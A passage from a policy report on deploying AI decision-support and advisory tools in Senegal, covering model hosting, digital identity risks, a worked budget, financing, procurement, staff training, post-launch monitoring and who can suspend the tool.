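Quality is the best argument for foreign models, because even a small gap can hurt many patients. In Orange's comparison, the open-weight Qwen model came fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Pro in Wolof after extra training, and much of the medical reasoning could be done in French anyway. But if a foreign model gave harmful advice in 3% of visits and a model hosted in Senegal did so in 4%, keeping the notes in the country would mean 1,000 more harmful answers per 100,000 visits. People who argue for sovereignty should weigh the actual difference once someone has measured it.

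The cost depends mostly on how many people use the tool. As an illustration, if each visit uses 10,000 tokens and a foreign model costs $3 per million tokens, one visit costs three cents. If a server in Senegal costs $60,000 a year, including electricity and an engineer's time, it becomes cheaper than the foreign model only above two million visits a year. The national patient record had logged only 310,000 medical services and prescriptions in total by November 2026. At that volume, the foreign model would cost about $9,300.

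Control over the model matters medically as well as politically. Suppliers regularly retire old models, so the version that passed a trial may be gone by the time a ministry wants to use it. The hub can keep an open-weight model unchanged for years and replace it only after testing the new version. The hub still depends on foreign chips and needs someone available to repair the server at night.

Senegal has begun to build its own service, SENEGAL-AI. The government's August 2026 paper for the ITU describes it as a system that lets several organisations share a language model securely. A laboratory at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar developed it, and it runs on the Taouey supercomputer. It could be a good place to run the hub's first tests. But a clinic needs answers whenever a patient is there, so the service would need a backup before nurses could rely on it.

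The hub could choose a different option for each task. Foreign models could draft school reading material or translate treatment guidelines, since neither task uses patient data. A small model could turn speech into text inside the health post, and a hosted model could process the notes. To see whether the hosted model is good enough, the hub could compare it with a foreign model on questions from Senegalese nurses, much as researchers compared models in Rwanda. If the foreign model were much safer, the hub would have a strong case for one of the exceptions in the security law.

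### What a digital identity would add

The agreement with the Gates Foundation also includes a universal digital identity, which would let everyone in Senegal prove electronically who they are. Like other digital public infrastructure, it is meant to be built once and used by many services.

With a digital identity, the nurse in Kolda could find Fatou's record from a hospital that treated her in Dakar last year, and the software could warn about a medicine that had made her ill. A farm service could use the same identity to send a seed subsidy to the right person by mobile money. Seyni Malan Fati, who advises the finance ministry on digital matters, expects the identity to help the state target subsidies better, according to allAfrica's *Identité numérique* (2026).

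Many AI tools don't need digital identity. A rain forecast requires a phone number and a location, and a general question about malaria requires neither. The 2008 act allows only data that are relevant and not excessive for their purpose, so a forecasting service that demanded an identity number could be breaking the law. The hub should not delay its first farm tools for the identity project.

Senegal already has parts of a digital identity system. It has issued biometric identity cards, which store physical features such as fingerprints, since 2016. A bill to amend the law on these cards was before the National Assembly in September 2026, according to Xalima's *Carte nationale d’identité biométrique* (2026) and Ka's *Direct Assemblée : Carte d’identité biométrique CEDEAO, les députés passent à l’action* (2026). It is unclear whether deputies passed it. The civil registry agency told reporters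 that month that the digitisation of its centres was 77% complete, according to allAfrica's *Modernisation de l'état civil* (2026). That figure tracks work on the centres and is a poor guide to how many people have a birth record.

In March 2026 the government launched a platform through which the finance, justice and health ministries can exchange data (Fall, 2026, *Senegal Launches Flagship Digital Projects Under its National Technology Program*). Six months later, the identity systems were still poorly connected. Zack Diop, who runs the state-owned computing company Synapsys, complained that each agency controlled its own system. He blamed governance and said technology was not a problem, though he may be optimistic about the technology because his company works in this business.

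At the same event, Mouhamed Diop of the CDP explained that officials have two designs to choose from, according to a second allAfrica article, *Identité numérique* (2026). One would merge the civil registry and the identity files into a single system, and the other would keep them separate but let them exchange data. A merged system would have fewer mismatched names, but one break-in could expose everything. Separate systems limit the damage, though engineers have to maintain the links between them. The CDP has helped prepare both options, which is awkward because it would normally have to authorise any link between the registry and the identity files.

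In September 2026, Fati said that Senegal had the skills but still had to define what its digital identity would be and how people would use it. He asked the government for a legal framework. The universal identity is therefore still at the design stage a year after the agreement.

The Gates Foundation's July 2026 grant to Sénégal Numérique may help with this stage, although the grant record does not mention identity. It provides $1.5 million over 24 months for "inclusive access to foundational digital public infrastructure" and for lessons that other countries can use. At about eight cents per person in Senegal, the grant is far too small to register everyone or issue new cards, but it could pay for a small team to design the system and connect services to it. Sénégal Numérique is an obvious choice for this work because its data centre will also hold the civil registry's data.

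Biometric Update reports that the foundation is leading a call to raise $500 million for digital public infrastructure worldwide and supports identity projects in Nigeria and Kenya. Senegal can learn from the mistakes of the many countries that started earlier.

### Exclusion, surveillance and leaks

An identity system can shut out the people who most need help. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), a report from New York University's human rights centre and two Ugandan organisations, estimated that up to a third of adults in Uganda had no national identity card. It described health centres that turned away women without a card, and older people who could not claim cash benefits without one.

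Two large randomised studies in India suggest that the harm from identity checks depends on the rules. In Jharkhand, people had to pass a fingerprint check to collect subsidised food. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) that the checks alone did not reduce theft, and that people who had not registered an identity beforehand lost about 10% of their benefits. Their earlier study of biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh, *Building State Capacity* (2016), found faster payments and less theft, with no loss of access. Andhra Pradesh kept paying many people who had no card, which probably explains much of the difference.

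Senegal could follow Andhra Pradesh and require health posts to treat patients who have no digital identity. It should also avoid an identity that exists only in a phone app, because just 43% of people use mobile internet, according to *Driving digital transformation of the economy in Senegal* (Adopo, Harrison-Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a report for the mobile industry's trade body. The cheapest internet phone costs about $31, or 42% of monthly income per person among the poorest 40%. A printed card or a number that people can say aloud would reach many more people.

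Surveillance is harder to guard against, because the state that runs the system could also abuse it. If every office used the same number for Fatou, an official could combine her tax, police and medical files in seconds. Senegal prosecutes people for homosexual acts, so a link between HIV clinics and the police could put patients in danger, and fear of one could keep people away from treatment. In 2020 Kenya's High Court told the government to put proper rules in place before proceeding with a national identity database, and in 2021 it ruled the rollout of the new cards unlawful because officials had not first assessed the risks to privacy.

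Supporters of digital identity reply that good design can prevent most abuse. Zack Diop argues that Senegal shouldn't connect everything and should, for example, treat financial data separately from basic personal details. Austria does something similar by giving each person a different number in each area of government, so the tax office can't use its number to look up a medical file. Estonians can check online who has opened their records. These measures protect well against officials who snoop, but less well against a government that decides to change the rules, so Senegal needs to set the limits in law and have a regulator that can enforce them.

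Leaks can do lasting harm because people can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint. In 2018 a reporter at the Indian newspaper *The Tribune* paid 500 rupees, about $8, for access to names and addresses in Aadhaar, the national identity system. The agency in charge replied that the fingerprints were safe. That may be true, but it doesn't protect people whose addresses are being sold. Senegal has had several cyberattacks recently, and Diouf told deputies that the attackers mostly wanted money. Committee members also worried about the foreign companies that handle data for identity cards and driving licences.

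Paper records aren't safe either, because registers burn and the civil registry agency still struggles with forged documents. The best protection is to store less in one place. An identity system only has to confirm that Fatou is who she says she is, so it can answer the health post with a yes or no and hold no medical data. A thief who broke into it would learn her name and address, but nothing about her illness.

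## Paying for a tool and keeping it running after the grant

Running the language model is a small part of what a national AI tool costs. Agweyu and colleagues report that the model cost an average of four US cents per patient in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. That figure leaves out computers, internet access, electricity, training and technical support. Penda's clinics already had most of these, but a health post near Kolda may have none. The ministry won't have to pay these costs while a grant covers them.

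### A worked budget

Suppose Senegal put similar software in all its public health posts. The four cents comes from a real deployment, and every other figure in the table is an assumption. There seems to be no recent public count of visits to health posts, so the example assumes 10 million a year, or slightly more than one for every two people. It also assumes 1,500 posts.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Dollars |
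|---|---|---|
| Model use | 10 million visits at $0.04 | 400,000 |
| Devices | Two per post at $300 each, replaced every three years | 300,000 |
| Internet | $20 a month per post | 360,000 |
| Electricity | $1,000 solar kits at half the posts, lasting five years | 150,000 |
| Training | Two people per post at $100 each | 300,000 |
| Support | 20 technicians at $10,000 each | 200,000 |
| Monitoring and updates | Ten doctors and engineers at $20,000 each | 200,000 |
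| Total | | 1,910,000 |

The total is 1.08 billion francs, or about 19 cents per visit, and the model accounts for only a fifth of it. The conversion uses a rate of 566 francs to the dollar, which is implied by allAfrica's report on Senegal's latest loan talks.

The health ministry's 2026 budget is 217.3 billion francs, according to *Projet de budget 2026 du Ministère de la Santé*, a report by the National Assembly's finance committee (Commission des Finances et du Contrôle budgétaire). *Senegal Maps 2026 Digital Drive With World Bank Backing* (Njoya, 2026) reports that the digital ministry has 81.06 billion.

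| | Francs per year | Share of health budget | Share of digital budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, half the cost | 0.11 billion | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| Model only | 0.23 billion | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| Model only, double the cost | 0.45 billion | 0.21% | 0.56% |
| Whole service, half the cost | 0.54 billion | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| Whole service | 1.08 billion | 0.50% | 1.33% |
| Whole service, double the cost | 2.16 billion | 1.00% | 2.67% |

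(The digital budget may be slightly larger. Diop (2025), in *2026 Communication Budget*, gives 85.15 billion francs for the version that deputies debated in December 2025, which would lower the share for the whole service to 1.27%.)

Doubling the model's price or the number of visits would raise the total by only 21%, and halving the price would lower it by 10%. A hub that bargains hard over the model's price but doesn't budget for broken tablets will therefore save little.

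The real cost could be much higher. The Gates Foundation's programme with OpenAI has about $50,000 per clinic to spend by 2028. If every Senegalese post cost that much over three years, the bill would be $25 million a year, or 6.5% of the health budget. That programme probably pays for setting up several tools, so its average is a poor guide to the running cost of one. Still, that average is 13 times the estimate in the table, so the hub should publish what its first 20 or so posts cost before anyone promises a national service.

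The tool would cost half a per cent of the ministry's budget, but the ministry has already committed most of its money. Salaries take 42% of the budget. The programme that pays for care has 2.5 billion francs for goods and services, and the tool would use 44% of that, although hospitals and clinics also receive money through transfers. The budget has no line for buying ambulances, so an official who asks for a line for AI will have to explain why AI should come first. The health minister told deputies that partners, companies and other funds had made it possible to distribute about a hundred ambulances since April 2024.

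The request would be easier to defend if the tool saved staff time. Bill Gates told Reuters in January 2026 that AI could make a typical visit "about twice as fast". In the AI Consult trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes both with and without the tool. Gates was also thinking of tools that reduce paperwork, which might save more time. Until someone measures time savings in Senegalese health posts, the ministry shouldn't include them in its budget.

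### What the state can afford

The Senegalese government has very little room for new commitments. After it took office in 2024, it revealed large debts that the previous administration had misreported. The Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF’s Good Offices* (2026), prepared for its creditors, puts public debt at about 112% of yearly national output at the end of 2024. The figure before the audit was 73%. Reuters' *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026) gives 132% for the same date. Most of the difference between 112% and 132% probably comes from the estimate of output, which the authorities have since raised by about a fifth.

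The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, froze a $1.8 billion programme over the misreporting. On 1 September 2026, its staff and the government agreed on a new three-year programme worth $2.2 billion. The IMF's board still had to approve it in early December. Senegal must first finish its budget framework and secure financing from its partners, according to Ncube (2026), in *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan*.

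In late November, governments that have lent to Senegal formed a committee co-chaired by China and France, according to Channel Africa's *Senegal's bilateral lenders form official creditor committee*. It will negotiate over the debt under the Common Framework, a scheme the G20 group of large economies set up for such cases. The Center for Global Development's *Senegal’s Referee Problem* argues that Senegal could become the scheme's first quick success or the fifth country to face a long wait under it.

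Spending cuts have already begun. The deficit fell from 11.7% of output in 2024 to 5.4% in 2025, and the government wants to bring it below the West African monetary union's 3% limit. Closing the remaining gap would take about 620 billion francs a year at the 2025 size of the economy, nearly three times the health ministry's budget. The government plans to do much of this by cutting subsidies and transfers and holding down the wage bill, with the largest cuts in the first years of the IMF programme. From 2027 it will protect a minimum level of social spending, but it is unclear whether that would include software for nurses.

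The hub will also be looking for ministries to take over its tools in those first years. A ministry that has to hold down its wage bill can't easily hire 20 technicians, even if it can find the money for the software. It may also agree to take over a tool and then lose the budget for it in the next round of cuts.

Because of the budget calendar, the hub would have less than the full three years of a grant to show results. Parliamentary committees examined the health ministry's 2026 budget on 15 November 2025, and ministries normally draft their requests months earlier. If a grant ended in mid-2029, the tool would need a line in the 2029 budget, so the hub would have to show good results by about spring 2028, only a year and a half after the launch in Dakar.

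A gradual handover would help. The ministry could pay 10% of the cost in the first year, 40% in the second and all of it after that. In the worked budget, the first payment would be about 108 million francs. If the ministry can't find that much while the hub is paying the rest, it probably won't find ten times as much later, and the hub would learn this early enough to look for another owner.

Foreign donors are also less likely than they were to rescue a service. The Gates Foundation has estimated that global aid for health fell by just under 27% in 2025, Reuters reports. The estimate is global, so Senegal may have lost more or less. If donors stop paying for malaria medicine, the ministry will rightly buy the medicine itself before paying for software.

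### Who could pay

The health ministry is the best long-term payer for a tool that nurses use, because it already employs many of the people involved and would not need to bill anyone. The digital ministry could pay for shared costs such as servers and connections. Its budget grew by 38.7% in 2026, but nearly 60% of it is for investment, and the rest is needed for many other things. According to Seneweb's *Communication*, 13.6 billion francs is for modernising the communications sector. If the two ministries share the bill, they should put the split in writing, or each may wait for the other to pay.

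Insurers could cover the tool by paying slightly more for each consultation, about 108 francs for the whole service. The health minister wants more people to join the public insurance scheme, so this source of funding could grow. But insurers that already pay clinics late would pay this late too, and someone else would have to cover the cost for patients without insurance.

Charging patients 108 francs would also raise enough money on paper, but small fees can keep many people away. Deputies already complain about the cost of care, including hospital tickets that sometimes cost 10,000 francs, or about $18. In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (2010), Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas offered mosquito nets to pregnant women at Kenyan clinics. When the price rose from nothing to $0.60, the share of women who took a net fell by 60 percentage points. The effect would probably be smaller for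 a sick child's consultation, which is more urgent, but parents who stayed home to avoid the fee would not benefit from better software.

Telecoms companies could help most with connections. Adopo and colleagues report that 4G covers 97% of the population and 92% of people in rural areas. But about 35% of 4G masts are more than a kilometre from the electricity grid, and when a mast has no power, every health post that depends on it loses its connection. Senegal has a universal service fund, meant to bring telecoms to places that companies would otherwise neglect. Adopo and colleagues want it to subsidise running costs as well as construction in rural areas, which could include internet for health posts. In the same industry report, they also ask the government to cut two telecoms levies, from 4.5% and 5% to 3% each. A company that offers a health service free data may therefore want something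 in return.

Another donor could pay for the equipment. The World Bank has committed 95.05 billion francs to a digital economy project in Senegal, which Njoya reports covers electronic patient records and developing uses for AI. This project would suit the hub better than a separate AI grant, because decision support needs the patient record anyway. But it runs from 2023 to 2028, so it could end at about the same time as the hub's own grant. It makes sense to buy equipment with temporary money, provided the ministry has agreed to replace it.

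For a nurse's tool, the most realistic mix of funding is probably World Bank money for devices, the universal service fund for internet, and the health ministry for everything else. The weather agency or the agriculture ministry should pay for farmers' weather forecasts, because they cost little per person and it would be hard to stop farmers from passing them on to neighbours who hadn't paid.

### Buying from a start-up

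The maker of a successful pilot may still have to compete for a national contract, because public buyers normally have to invite competing offers above a certain value. They often ask bidders for several years of accounts, earlier contracts of a similar size and a bank guarantee. These rules protect the state from favouritism and from suppliers that collapse, but they also exclude many start-ups, including some that built the tool the state now wants to buy. Senegal's procurement rules may make allowances for small companies, and the hub should ask the procurement regulator about this before it chooses its first tools.

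A competitive tender could force a ministry to buy a cheaper product that nobody has tested on patients, even after it has spent two years testing another company's tool. The ministry could avoid this by requiring every bidder to pass the same safety tests and by giving weight to evidence from real clinics. It could also announce before the pilot that the contract will be open to competition, so that other companies have time to prepare. Smaller contracts, for one region or for support alone, would let a start-up bid for work it can handle.

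Winning may be just as dangerous for a small company, because the Senegalese state has large unpaid bills. In early September 2026 Cheikh Diba, who had defended the 2026 budget as finance minister, announced that companies would receive 300 billion francs of what they were owed, according to a headline published beside Ndongo (2026), in *Rationalisation des dépenses et traitement de la dette*. The payment will help suppliers, but it also shows how much they had been waiting for. If a start-up spends $50,000 a month on a service and the ministry pays six months late, the company needs $300,000 in the bank to keep going. A large firm can borrow that much, but a start-up may have to shut the service down.

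The hub could set aside part of its grant to pay suppliers on time and collect the money from the ministry later. That would protect suppliers only while the grant lasted, and the hub would lose money if the ministry never paid. The contract should also give the state a copy of the software, the data and the operating instructions if the supplier fails. Otherwise, a single bankruptcy could end the service at 1,500 health posts.

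### Training and the promised jobs

Running tools at national scale would create some of the unglamorous jobs that Thiam spoke of at the launch, such as repairing tablets, answering a helpline, checking Wolof transcripts and visiting health posts where nobody uses the software. But the worked budget pays for only 30 full-time jobs, and the government would need 5,000 services of that size to create the 150,000 direct jobs it wants from its digital strategy.

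It also matters who employs these people. Contract health workers were waiting for late salaries in November 2025, when the government told deputies that an emergency decree would provide the money. A technician on a similar contract might leave for a telecoms company, taking two years of experience with the tool. Permanent posts would be more attractive, but the government is trying to limit its wage bill.

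Health workers need regular training because they change jobs and the software changes too. A one-day course can teach nurses how to operate the software, but learning when to doubt its advice takes longer. Practice cases with deliberate mistakes are probably the best way to teach that skill. At Penda, Korom and colleagues saw little change in treatment errors until the company began coaching its officers. A Senegalese district could give one experienced nurse a day a week to coach the others, which costs less than sending everyone back to Dakar for training.

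Training costs much the same whether or not staff use the tool afterwards. If nurses have to open the advice themselves and do so in only a quarter of visits, the bill for running the model falls to $100,000, but all other costs stay the same. The tool then costs 64 cents, instead of 19, for each visit in which someone reads the advice.

Following the software blindly is also risky. In the AI Consult trial, reviewers rated 91.8% of the red alerts sound and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. If one in ten visits to Senegal's health posts led to a red alert, there would be a million alerts a year. At the trial's rates, 918,000 of them would be sound and 42,000 unsafe or inappropriate, so nurses could not safely follow or ignore them all. A newer model may do better, but nurses would still need the time and knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Managers should therefore not reward nurses simply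 for following the software.

Farm advisers, by contrast, have to explain uncertainty to people who may have a season's income at stake. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it should stay dry about three times in ten, and a farmer who loses seed on one of those occasions may blame the adviser. Advisers could train on forecasts from past seasons. They would decide what to recommend, see what the weather did and practise explaining a forecast that turned out badly. They also need a way to report bad advice, since farmers will usually complain to them first.

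### What to track after launch

Four measures would catch most problems. The limits in the table are examples, and the ministry should set its own before the launch, when nobody has a bad result to defend.

| Measure | How to collect it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software records how often staff open the advice | A post falls below half of visits for a month |
| Errors | Doctors read 400 randomly chosen records a month | More than 24 contain unsafe advice |
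| Complaints | Staff and patients phone a free number in their own language | Any report of serious harm, or several similar reports in a week |
| Model updates | Engineers run old and new versions on the same cases | The new version makes a dangerous mistake that the old one didn't |

Usage records can show that nurses in one district have stopped opening the advice, but not why. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, a study of the tool at Penda, combined data from every consultation between February and October 2024 with the views of 42 staff. The hub could do the same on a small scale by phoning ten nurses whenever use drops. The reason may be a slow connection or a broken charger, either of which would be much cheaper to fix than the model.

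The limit of 24 unsafe records is based on a normal rate of 4% unsafe advice. In 400 records, that would be 16 on average, and the number would usually vary between 8 and 24 by chance. If the true rate doubled to 8%, doctors would find more than 24 in about nine months out of ten. They would usually miss a rise from 4% to 5%, so the hub should also add up the results over a year. At ten minutes per record, the monthly check takes about 67 hours, or almost two weeks of one doctor's time. The 2024 safety review at Penda by Agweyu and colleagues shows that the method is practical, but somebody has to keep paying for it after the researchers leave.

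Updates are risky because even a better model can make patient care worse for a while. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that people learn when a system tends to be wrong, and that a more accurate version can reduce their performance if it makes mistakes in new places. A nurse who has learned to double-check the software's doses for infants may not think to check its advice on pregnancy. The supplier should tell staff what has changed and release the update at a few health posts first. Engineers should be able to restore the old version within hours, as long as its supplier still offers it.

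### Who can switch it off

Every nurse should be able to close the tool and keep working without giving a reason. A district's chief doctor should be able to suspend it locally, for example after a run of wrong advice about one disease. For a national suspension, the health ministry should name one senior doctor who can act the same day without asking the minister, the hub or the Gates Foundation. The hub and the supplier both have reasons to keep the service running, so neither should be able to overrule that doctor. But both should be able to stop the tool themselves, because an engineer may be the first to notice a problem.

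Restarting a tool should be harder than stopping it. An independent group of doctors could review what went wrong and publish its decision, even if it is embarrassing. For farm forecasts, the head of the weather agency could have the same power to stop the messages, with radio stations ready to broadcast a correction in each language. A correction that arrives a week late may be worthless, because farmers can't undo their planting.

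All of this depends on nurses remembering how to manage without the software, so health posts should keep the printed treatment guidelines and spend a day without the tool every few months. If a ministry can't switch a tool off for one planned day, it would be slow to do so in an emergency.
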